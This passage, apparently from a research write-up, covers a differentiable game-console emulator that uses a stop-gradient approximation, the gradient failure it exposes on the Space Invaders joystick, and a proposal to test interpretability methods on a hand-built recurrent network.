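The output always equals the exact value, "hard", so the game runs exactly as it should. Because "hard" has no gradient, the stop gradient sg, also used in vector quantisation, makes the gradient come from the approximation, "soft", as a substitute.

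The researchers tested this on the joystick in Space Invaders, which moves a cannon left or right. The ordinary gradient was zero everywhere, so an analyst relying on it would conclude that the joystick doesn't affect the screen. With a smooth approximation of the cannon's position, the gradient was nonzero only at the cannon and had opposite signs for left and right. It was correctly zero for up and down. The researchers partly ensured this success by putting the approximation where they already knew the problem was. The ordinary gradient's failure is the more useful result, because only someone who already knows how the joystick affects the screen can be sure that the zero is wrong.

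Maier and colleagues say the console is not yet a benchmark for explanation methods, and they don't study a trained agent. The console's known workings are those of the game, so they can't confirm that a cluster of an agent's activations is a strategy. As a control, an analyst could still cluster the console's memory during play and check whether the clusters match routines in the game's program.

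To test the methods on an agent, a researcher would need a network whose strategy they already know. They could, for example, build a small recurrent network by hand, with one unit that stores the current option, and then mix that unit's activity with the others' so that the option is no longer obvious. They could then check whether clustering finds the option and whether the swap test changes it.
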